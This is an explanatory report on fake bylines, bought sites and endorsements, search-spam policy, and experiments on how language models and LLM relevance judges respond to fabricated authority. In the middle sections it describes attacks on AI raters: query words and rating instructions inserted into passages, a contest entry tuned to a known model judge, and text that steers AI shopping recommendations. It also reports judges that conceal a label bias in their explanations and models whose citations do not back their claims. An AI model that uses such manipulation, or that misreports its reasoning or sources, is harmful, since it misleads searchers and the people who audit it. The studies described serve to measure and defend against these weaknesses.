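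Imitating a news site does not always attract readers. Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, found more than 12 apparently invented reporters on three linked business news sites, and every article it tested came up as probably machine-written. Its report, *Dubious B2B sites suspected of using AI-generated reporters*, gives traffic estimates of 166 visits a month for Warehouse Insider and 798 unique visitors for The Supply Chainer. Similarweb detected no audience for the third site, Security Guys. The three scored 5, 13 and 3 out of 100 on a commercial measure of a site's standing.

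Invented reporters were not enough to win readers there. The contrast with Space Daily's estimated ten million page views a month fits the idea that a site's established reputation matters more than the author box. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups of sites also differ in subject, output and probably skill. A test would have to change only the credential on otherwise identical pages.

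### Fake writers and sources in established outlets

Fake authors also appear in publications that didn't invent them. In 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published articles by authors with AI-generated portraits. The magazine said an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the articles and assured it that humans wrote and edited them. According to PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, the magazine removed the content, ended the partnership and acknowledged that AdVon had its writers use pen names.

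Fake writers can also get published by established outlets as freelance journalists. Wired, Business Insider and other outlets published features by "Margaux Blanchard", whom Press Gazette exposed as apparently fictitious. Tangermann's *Wired and Business Insider Accidentally Published AI-Generated Slop Articles* reports that several outlets withdrew the articles because they suspected a machine had made up the stories. Business Insider, which had run two pieces under that name, then went through its archive and deleted at least 34 more articles under 13 other bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*.

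Some fake profiles last for years. Press Gazette identified four financial journalists who do not appear to exist, though together they had published more than 1,000 articles in outlets including Forbes, HuffPost and VentureBeat. Their portraits were stock photos or probably AI-generated. All four repeatedly promoted cryptocurrencies from clients of one publicity firm, MarketAcross. A managing partner denied that the firm's employees operated the profiles (Futurism, *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto*, 2026). None of the outlets could give Press Gazette evidence that the writers were real.

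An impostor can also be a quoted source in someone else's article. The podcast The Future of You describes fake experts, including travel specialists and palace insiders, who appeared in newspapers across Britain. Somebody had created them, with synthetic biographies, to supply journalists with quotations. Sometimes the publisher invents an expert and claims they work for a real organization. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found five nonexistent people quoted as its experts within two months. All five appeared on a site called News-USA Today, which has no connection with the newspaper USA Today.

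These cases weaken the outside evidence that raters depend on. When a national newspaper quotes a fake psychologist, a rater who searches for the name will find the quotation in an independent source. A link from the newspaper to the psychologist's website also counts as evidence for a ranking model, so the editors' mistake carries over to the search engine.

None of this shows how common fake experts are. Journalists tend to find the careless ones, such as those with stock portraits. In a Canadian case that Mancini mentions, a publication's nonexistent reporters began to produce error messages. A fake with a portrait that appears nowhere else, a consistent history and accurate articles might never attract attention, and neither would the many fakes that nobody reads. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to draw authors at random from search results and verify each one.

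### Expired domains and purchased news sites

Someone who buys an established website can quickly acquire a reputation that took years to build. Links to the site still work after the sale, so a ranking model that counts links or keeps a quality score for each site will continue to credit the new owner until it detects the change.

Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ, said in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* that he started buying established sites because new ones took a lot of work and people searching for a topic saw bigger, older sites first. WIRED reporter Kate Knibbs found that his network had grown to more than 2,000 sites. They included the former web addresses of Apple Daily, a well-known Hong Kong newspaper, and an official Vatican website, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

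One way to borrow a reputation is what Google (2024) calls expired domain abuse, which it defined in March 2024 as buying an expired domain name and reusing it, mainly to manipulate rankings, for content with little or no value to users. Google's example is a former medical site's domain that now hosts poor casino pages. Its rater guidelines also include a former elementary school's domain with casino content and a former medical charity's domain used to sell commercial medical products. Such pages get the Lowest rating. Google suggests that raters who notice a mismatch between a site's address and its content look up old copies of the site in the Internet Archive.

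Comparing old and new copies of a website works well for spotting a takeover when a school's site has become a casino's. It would work less well if the buyer kept the site's subject. Space Daily still covered space after Brown Brothers Media bought it, so its old and new copies might look much alike to a layperson.

The definition also doesn't obviously cover Brown Brothers Media's purchase, because it concerns expired domains and the company bought working publications. Google has other rules that fit better, including one against scaled content abuse, which means generating many pages mainly for the owner's benefit with little value for readers. Under that rule, though, the evidence has to come from the articles, because the change of owner is legal and honest companies also buy struggling newspapers.

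*Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Clickout Media, a British company, also bought working news sites to exploit their standing in Google and promote online casinos. "Parasite SEO" is the trade's name for placing material on a reputable site to borrow its rank. Some journalists lost their jobs to AI-powered writers. Google removed some of the sites from its results after Press Gazette's reporting, so the press seems to have prompted the action in this case too.

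An anonymous complainant then told Google that the exposé of 25 March 2026 infringed the copyright of an article in The Verge on a similar topic. Google removed the exposé from its search results but restored it by 31 March. Later in the year, a body calling itself DRF Corp made a similar complaint against an article about three British sports news sites that Clickout had bought and staffed with AI-generated reporters. Google removed that article too, although the work it had supposedly copied was a Reddit post about casinos, according to Press Gazette.

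Ponsford does not identify who was behind the first complaint. The method matters for ranking because raters search Google for bad news about a site, and while the exposé is missing, a bought site has a better reputation than it deserves. Somebody used a form to remove unfavourable evidence, whereas imitators elsewhere in this history add favourable evidence.

### Site reputation abuse and the European inquiry

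Someone who wants to use a site's reputation can rent space on the site instead of buying all of it. Google uses the term "site reputation abuse" for third-party content that appears on an established site mainly because of the ranking signals the site has already earned. Third parties include freelancers and companies that supply ready-made pages. Examples include a medical site that hosts an advertiser's page about the best casinos and a news site that hosts an outside company's coupons to exploit the news site's reputation.

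The guidelines do not count outside authorship alone as abuse, and they exempt syndicated news, forums, opinion columns, and advertising features meant for a publication's own readers. Whether a page is abusive depends on the publisher's purpose, which neither a rater nor a program can observe. For example, a coupon page may help readers while also exploiting the newspaper's search ranking.

Google's advice to site owners who break its policy shows that the problem is the borrowed reputation. *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that moving the content to another established site may create the same violation there. Moving it to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to cause trouble, provided the owner follows the other spam rules. Coupons that violate the policy on an established site can therefore be acceptable on a new one. An owner who moves them must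 also ask Google to lift the "manual action", a penalty that its staff impose by hand.

Publishers complained that Google's policy systematically disadvantages them in search results, reduces their advertising revenue and distorts competition. The European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restrains the largest online platforms. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026). Google had defended the policy.

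On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying manual spam demotions for users in the European Union, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein in an attempt to settle the case, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rules elsewhere did not change. The threat of a fine prompted this partial concession. At the start of September, Google still faced that threat and had not yet secured a settlement.

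The publishers' complaint is partly justified, because the policy lets Google judge their motives while it sells advertising on many of the same searches. But a newspaper earns its reputation through its reporting, and that reputation is poor evidence about a coupon supplier the newspaper has never vetted. If Google cannot demote such pages by hand, it needs ranking models that score a section of a site separately from the rest. Otherwise, readers in Europe will see more third-party pages that rank well because of the host site's reputation.

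### Bought endorsements

Praise from other sites is harder to fake than a biography, but it can often be bought. Seals of approval are the oldest example online. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with a privacy seal were safer than sites without one. He compared lists of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

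SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of trust seals, as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The seal was therefore weak evidence against a site, and the difference persisted when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. He attributes it to adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved trust, and dubious sites had more reason to apply because they gained more from a seal than already trusted sites did. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and was weak evidence that a site was trustworthy.

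SiteAdvisor measured whether a site was safe to use, not whether its articles were accurate, so the percentages don't apply to medical advice or news. The argument still applies to any badge that an issuer sells with little checking.

Fake endorsements sometimes come from fake publications. Press Gazette found two largely machine-written websites posing as the Los Angeles and Liechtenstein editions of Forbes. Forbes confirmed that both were fake. A publicity agency, Baden Bower, appeared to be connected with them, and a person who seemed to represent the agency appeared to offer a reporter a guaranteed place on the Los Angeles site for a fee.

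Baden Bower also appeared to be connected with an awards scheme, the Global Recognition Awards, and was listed among its winners. Press Gazette's *Fake Forbes websites and the PR agency offering guaranteed coverage* reports that the agency's home page quotes praise and links to the false Liechtenstein edition of Forbes as the source. The awards site quotes the same edition. Anyone who follows the links finds a magazine, an award and an agency that endorse one another, although no independent person has examined any of them. A rater who counts outside mentions would score the agency well, but one who asks who runs each site, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers did, is much more likely to notice that the endorsements are not independent.

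There is a similar market for stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users give stars to projects, and many people treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (first released in 2024), Hao He and colleagues searched the site's records from 2019 to 2024 for suspicious patterns, such as groups of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspected fake stars, with a steep rise in 2024. Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malicious software.

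He and colleagues also found that fake stars helped a project attract real ones for less than two months and then became a liability. This is better evidence than a single exposé because the study follows many projects over time. But the stars it identifies are only suspected fakes, and its search would miss fake accounts that behave like ordinary users, which may be the more effective ones.

Researchers can also buy citations. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), surveyed staff at highly ranked universities and found that many use Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, to evaluate scientists. They then bought 50 citations for an invented scientist from a service that sells them. Google Scholar counted these citations, though the purchase doesn't show what share of all citations are bought. Bought citations are a problem for a ranking model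 because Google's guidelines list citations among the evidence of a professional author's reputation.

### Google's rules on invented authors

Once a rater notices an invented author, the page gets the Lowest rating. Search Engine Journal reports that Google added examples to this rule in 2025, including machine-written content under a made-up author with a generated portrait, and a creator who falsely claims to be a medical professional. An accurate article on influenza by an invented doctor should still get Lowest. Raters may also give that rating to a highly untrustworthy page even if they cannot prove it harmful.

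In October 2026, Google added a paragraph to its advice for site owners on writing helpful content. Google wrote that generated headshots, made-up names and false credentials are deceptive when they make content look like the work of human experts, and that deception makes a page untrustworthy to users and to its "automated quality systems". A copy of the page saved in June did not include the paragraph. In *Google Warns Against Deceptive Authorship Information*, Schwartz (2026) notes that Google had previously told him it was not worried about faked author information.

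Google did not announce a ranking update with the new text. The paragraph also does not explain how an automated system would recognise a fabricated profile, as Search Engine Journal observes. Not giving details makes sense if publishing a method would help imitators avoid detection, but outsiders then cannot tell whether Google has a working detector or is only trying to deter fabrication.

The warning is compatible with Google's earlier statement that bylines do not help pages rank, because a system could ignore honest bylines and penalise false ones. To tell them apart, it would need evidence from outside the page, such as an employer's staff list or a professional register. If Google instead trained a detector on raters' labels, the detector would learn to catch the profiles that raters catch. Fake profiles that fooled the raters would be labelled as real experts in the training data.

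## Tests of false authority on neural rankers and language models

The effect of a false credential by itself is hard to judge from cases on the open web. In a laboratory, researchers can isolate this effect by changing one sign of authority in a text and giving both versions to the same model. Most of these researchers have tested large language models, which now choose and summarise sources for AI search engines and sometimes do the work of human raters.

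### The early experiments

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how language models choose between web pages that contradict each other. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected paragraphs on both sides from Google results. They gave each of five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, one paragraph for yes and one for no, and told it to answer using only those two. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

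Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the paragraphs that argued for yes. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it, compared with a control edit that only thanked the reader. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when nearly all the text stayed the same. They concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore signs that people use to judge credibility. The text given to the models included no web addresses or dates, so the experiment did not test the effect of a site's reputation.

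Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite result. Their paper, first released in November 2023, coined the term "generative engine optimisation" for changing a page so that AI-written answers cite it or draw on it more. Martinez (2026) describes their test in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies. For each query, Aggarwal's team gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages and had the model answer again. Their main measure was a page's share of the words in the answer, with later words counting for less.

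| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7% |
| Citations of sources | 24.6% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% |
| Statistics | 25.2% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%. The model had already been given all five pages, and their shares add up to 100%, so one page's gain was taken from the others. The result therefore does not support the general promise of 40% more visibility that marketers often base on it. Citations also helped no more than fluent prose did, so it is doubtful that they worked by making the page seem authoritative.

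Other researchers asked models to judge which of two answers was better. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that invented references could change these verdicts. In their own test, Ye and colleagues had six models judge 150 pairs of answers before and after adding a fake citation to one answer in each pair. They also repeated judgements with nothing changed, because models sometimes change their verdicts anyway.

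| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The last column gives the best estimate of the citation's effect, but it is rough because the repeated judgements appear to cover a larger set of questions. By this measure, fake citations strongly affected ChatGPT and hardly affected GPT-4-Turbo. The figures count changes of verdict in either direction, so they do not measure how often citations moved a verdict towards the answer that contained them. In the cases that Ye and colleagues describe in detail, the judge openly preferred the answer with citations. Fake web links had less effect than fake books or quotations.

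### Why the findings seem to conflict

Each experiment gave the model a different task. When a model has to answer yes or no, adding references to a paragraph does not make it clearer which answer the paragraph supports. When a model has to write a full answer, quotations and figures give it material to reuse, so a page's share of the answer can grow even if the model does not treat the page as more reliable. A model judging two answers often has no documents to check them against, and a citation may be one of the few visible differences between them.

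Some edits also isolated authority better than others. Adding a statistic changes what a page claims as well as how expert it looks, and Aggarwal and colleagues did not strictly require the new figures to be true. A cleaner test would add a sign of authority that is irrelevant to the question, or compare a true figure with an impossible one.

### References and statistics in newer models

Later tests have mostly failed to reproduce the large gains from rewriting pages. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tried several methods on two tasks and six subject areas. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and area had a significant positive effect, and none of those was in question answering. Moving a document up the list the model reads was much more effective. In a similar test on shopping queries, ten of fifteen simple methods had no effect or a negative one, though systematically optimised prompts did better.

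Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, isolated individual features more strictly. The researchers, who work for the software company Sprinklr, gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in only one of 18 features. They replaced the brand names with invented ones and recorded which review the model cited first. Across 252,000 trials, being on topic and being first in the list nearly always decided the outcome. A stated price and a recent date also had large effects.

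Signs of trustworthiness mattered less but still helped. Among the six models, the odds ratio for a review that backed its claims with evidence, such as tests or certifications, was lowest in GPT-5.2, at 2.1. This means that GPT-5.2 would cite the review with evidence first in about 68% of typical pairs. Most of the models also preferred confident wording to cautious wording, which penalises specialists who state the limits of what they know. Better customer ratings had a reliable effect in only two or three models, and layout had almost no effect.

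The reviews did not test whether the evidence was genuine. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, did so with statistics that could not be correct. They showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of some quantity, then asked for a single best estimate. They measured the pull of one source as

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is that source's figure and c is the average of the others. The source preference index (SPI) is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the source.

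In one trial, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst claimed 49%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. A survey of 2,400 people, the study's sample size, has a margin of error of about two points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, for an SPI of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

When Pradhan and Goley showed models the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, nearly all of them identified the impossible interval. In the conversation, however, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average SPI of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased its influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence, so the models did respond to whether the method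 sounded appropriate, but they failed to check the numbers against the method.

Pradhan and Goley also examined two open models using probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes trained on one subject could detect whether a method sounded legitimate in another. They could also usually distinguish valid from impossible statistics when the model processed the claim alone, but did little better than chance when it compared several sources.

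Giving the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make helped only partly. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because models that came to trust the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their results for two models are more encouraging. Opus 4.5's SPI fell to 0.28 for impossible statistics and 0.50 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's fell to 0.26 and 0.54. But the checklist was written for a known flaw, and a search company would rarely know the flaw in advance.

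Citations can also make a model doubt a true claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims paired with real and fabricated citations. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, the error rate rose slightly in three models, hardly changed in one, and fell by about 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

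Khurana and colleagues describe this as susceptibility to authority, but those last three models seem instead to have become more likely to reject any claim, which would produce more mistakes on true claims and fewer on false ones. Some increase in rejections was reasonable, since half the citations came from a different field from the claim. For general knowledge, where the errors were worst, even the "real" citations were unrelated to the claims.

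### Institutions, titles and expert labels

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the name of a source matters when the content gives no reason to prefer either side. They invented people, buildings and organisations, and gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. They measured source preference as

SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

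where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses table A. If naming a government registry for table A and a social media user for table B raised that probability from 50% to 70%, the preference would be 0.20.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. The names were invented, so the models were responding to the type of source, which an imitator can fake by giving a new site the name of a newspaper or an official register.

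Models often switched to the less credible source's information when it appeared more than once, although repetition added no evidence. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79% with extra training that kept most of the original preferences. Without such a correction, an operator with many sites has an advantage over a single good source.

Prestige within a type of source seems to matter less. Khurana and colleagues varied the journals' prestige and the national origin of the authors' names in their citations, and found that both had negligible effects.

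A general label of expertise can still affect a judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured text labelled as an expert's over text labelled as human, and both over text labelled as a language model's or of unknown origin. They almost never mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts, so a company that audited only the explanations would miss the bias. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that work through a problem before answering. False appeals to authority in support of wrong answers affected these models more on factual questions than on questions of preference. On a chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right judgement but abandoned it after reading cited misinformation.

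These results suggest that models defer more when their confidence in the facts is low, which is also when a reader most needs a reliable source.

### When the rater is a language model

Search companies have begun to use language models as raters. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing has used them alongside expert human labellers since late 2022 to label search results for relevance. Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft chose a prompt whose labels agreed with feedback from real searchers, and by that standard the model could do substantially better than outside human judges. Bing regularly checks the model's labels against those of trained assessors.

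Language models are attractive for labelling relevance partly because they cost little. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) labelled 4,222 passages with GPT-4 for $29.49, less than a cent each. They compared nine models with human judges and found that the larger ones often agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. But most of the stronger models labelled more passages relevant than the human judges did. GPT-4 with a simple prompt labelled 53% of the passages relevant, compared with 33% for the judges.

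Many passages that the models wrongly judged relevant contained words from the query. To test whether these words caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into passages of random words. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o made this error much less often. Inserting the query into real but irrelevant passages generally caused more errors, though GPT-4 usually rated those passages only marginally relevant. Inserted instructions to give a high rating were less effective, and most of the large models ignored them when the rest of the passage was random words.

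Query words are a sign of relevance rather than authority, but authors can add them just as easily. Alaofi and colleagues warn that ranking models trained on such labels could inherit the error. With the simple prompt, GPT-4's labels agreed acceptably well with those of human judges, so a company that checked only agreement would have missed the problem.

A language model's ratings may also differ from its behaviour. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was and found little relation between these scores and the paragraphs' win rates. A model could therefore give a page a low trust score and still follow it when writing an answer.

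Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined what happens when language models both rank results and judge the ranking. They built a perfect ranking by sorting the top 100 results for each query by human relevance labels. They compared it with rankings by several language models and by BM25, an older formula based on matching words. The scores below are for the 2019 test queries, and a score of 1 means the best results come first in the right order.

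| Ranking | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing results in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a trained neural ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

The model judge scored both neural rankers above the ranking that people considered ideal. Bias toward related models cannot fully explain this, because RankT5 is based on an older language model from a different family.

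The likely explanation is that the rankers and the judge make similar mistakes, which the judge then counts as successes. The experiment cannot rule out that the models are right where the human labels are wrong, because it treats the human labels as correct. Either way, high scores from a model judge are weak evidence that a model-based ranking serves people better.

A score is also easier to game when the model that assigns it is known. Balog and colleagues describe a contest entry, reported by Clarke and Dietz, that was designed for a publicly known model judge. It ranked 5th under automatic scoring and 28th under human judging. If a search company used a widely available model as a rater, web authors could similarly test drafts on that model before publishing.

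Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite documents and found that neither Gemini 1.5 Pro nor RankT5 scored the rewrites higher, whereas Dai and colleagues had earlier found that neural rankers prefer machine-written text. Balog and colleagues tested only a few models and only plain rewriting, so text written specifically to score well might have done better.

### Which sources AI search engines cite

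AI search engines often cite pages that ordinary search does not rank highly. In an audit that Martinez describes, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) likewise found that Google's results contain only some of the pages ChatGPT cites. The difference may arise partly because AI search engines rewrite the query before searching, so a page outside the top 100 isn't necessarily obscure or unreliable.

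Most of the cited sources appear respectable, but far from all of them do. Vykopal and colleagues, also in Martinez's survey, classed between 71% and 86% of the sources as credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. These figures rely on credibility ratings, which have weaknesses even for sites nobody has tried to manipulate.

It is harder to tell why an engine chooses a particular source. An observational study found that AI search favours third-party coverage, which would give an advantage to sources that other sites discuss. The study had industry support, and Martinez points out that it does not show that obtaining coverage causes a recommendation. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes work by Bajemon and Rochet on modern engines, in which a page's general quality score was only weakly related to the order of citations. Relevance to the query predicted the order much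 better, as it had in the experiment by Wan and colleagues two years earlier.

Readers may treat a citation in an AI answer as a trust signal. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked reports that 14 models had written after searching the web. In the strongest commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and more than 80% led to pages on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Support also fell as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on search tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

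These figures may be somewhat harsh because the checking program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to support. But a working link to a relevant page does not show that the page supports the claim.

### From the laboratory to deployed search

Most of these experiments begin after the hardest step for an unknown site, which is getting a search engine to retrieve its page. Martinez breaks down the chance of a citation as

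P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Laboratory tests usually measure only how often an engine cites a page after retrieving it. Suppose an engine always searches, retrieves a page for 30% of relevant queries and cites it in 20% of those cases, so it cites the page for 6% of relevant queries. If a rewrite raises the citation rate after retrieval to 25% but reduces retrieval to 20%, the engine cites the page for only 5% of relevant queries.

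The SAGEO Arena test used 171,003 documents and included retrieval and ranking. Rewriting the body of a page to attract citations reduced its presence in the top 20 by about 9% and, after a second ranking step, in the top 10 by 16%. Final citations fell by 6%. Methods that had worked when the model was given the pages directly therefore reduced citations when the pages first had to be retrieved and ranked.

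Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which commercial systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%. They used text designed to steer the model, not false credentials, and the products have changed since.

Filters stop some attacks of this kind. In tests by Nimase and colleagues, at least one of two simple detectors flagged adversarial text in most set-ups, but some fluent rewrites passed both. A false biography would probably pass too, because it reads like a true one. Martinez warns that stricter filters may penalise small publishers who describe their products honestly.

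The laboratory results probably overstate how much a false credential helps an unknown site, which must first get past retrieval, site-wide quality signals and spam rules. They may understate the danger from an established site under new owners. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced publishers' names, so neither experiment could measure the effect of a real site's reputation. An operator like Brown Brothers Media has both that reputation and invented experts.

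Evidence from live sites is scarce. Martinez found no technique whose effect on whether AI search engines discover a page was stable over time and across platforms. In one of the few field studies, Watanabe and Nakayashiki tracked visits from ChatGPT to a website after some of its pages had been optimised for AI answers. Visits rose 5.7-fold, but they also rose 3.5-fold on unchanged pages because ChatGPT was growing. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation multiplied visits by 1.8. They could not rule out chance in a stricter check, which looked for equally large changes at times when no pages had been changed.

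## How search measures degrade once authors optimise for them

One author who rewrites a page to raise its ranking does a search engine little harm. The damage builds up when many authors make the same change and engineers then train the next model on the altered pages. Goodhart's law covers several different processes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal behind it. The search examples here are invented, except for keyword stuffing.

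- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a page's score is its quality plus a random error, the pages with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky, so the top result is usually not quite as good as its score.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values far outside the range in which engineers observed the relationship. A page with 200 links is probably more useful than one with 20. But the pages with the most links of all may be login pages, or the home page of a company whose software puts a link on every customer's site.
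- Causal Goodhart occurs when the people who use a measure change it directly. A search company that wants better articles might give every publisher a tool that adds a list of references automatically. Careful authors tend to cite their sources, but the tool makes nobody more careful.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people, with aims of their own, act on the measure. Deepak P and colleagues put the keyword stuffing of the 1990s in this category.

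Regressional and extremal effects can occur even when authors don't respond to the measure. To correct for regressional effects, *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. If quality and error have equal variance and both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a page's quality is half its score. Halving every score gives engineers a better estimate of the top page's quality, but it doesn't help them find a better page because the order stays the same. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relationship between score and quality can change abruptly.

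Training can lead a model to reward features that accompany quality but don't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so long answers are often good. A model that learns to score answers may then use length as a feature, and selecting for its score produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversaries often work through the other mechanisms. Someone who buys 10,000 links changes a page's link count directly and also pushes it into a range where link counts were never very informative.

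### Selecting the top of a noisy score

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turned part of this into mathematics. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal (here, a page's quality), M is its score and ξ is the error. If the error is independent of quality, the correlation between score and quality over all pages is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + Var(ξ)/Var(G))

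which is 0.71 when the two vary equally. A search engine does not show people all pages, however, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang examined what happens among pages whose score is above some cut-off as the cut-off rises. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare. A power law has a heavy tail: its extreme values are uncommon, but far more common than under a normal distribution.

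| Quality | Error | Correlation among top pages | Average quality of top pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls very slowly towards 0 | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly 0 beyond some cut-off | Stops rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then falls back to the average of all pages |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

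Selecting on the score still helps when errors are normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If quality and error are independent and have equal variance, the average quality of pages above a high cut-off is about half the cut-off, so raising the cut-off still raises average quality. The correlation between score and quality fades among the remaining pages because their scores are similar, which makes small differences in score a poor guide to which page is best.

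The power-law case is stranger, because among the top pages a higher score is a sign of lower quality. If the error's density falls as 1/xᵏ and the cut-off m is high enough, the expected score of a page that has quality g and passes the cut-off is

m + (m − g) / (k − 2)

With k = 5 and a cut-off of 10, a page of quality 1, the maximum, needs an error of at least 9 to reach the cut-off, while a page of quality 0 needs at least 10. Heavy-tailed errors that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more, so among pages that reach the cut-off, the expected score is 13.3 for quality 0 and 13.0 for quality 1.

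El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be with errors of this kind. The selected share of pages should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and quality. A proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for picking the top 14%, and picking the top 1% requires 0.99995. A search engine that shows ten results out of a million matching pages selects the top 0.001%. No trust signal comes near the correlation this requires, so a search engine has to rely on its errors having light tails or quality having heavier ones.

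The outlook is worse if errors tend to be larger for worse pages. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case of this kind in which average quality falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed another in which average quality falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Errors on the web may well follow this pattern, since an author who cannot write a good medical article has more reason to inflate its score by other means.

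### A thousand pages and ten imitators

Neither paper models an opponent who adds to the error on purpose, but a small calculation shows the effect of one. A search engine scores 1,000 pages, with quality and error each following a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This would be the benign case, except that ten of the authors are imitators who add 5 to their pages' scores by displaying false signs of expertise. On average, the imitators are no better or worse than the other authors.

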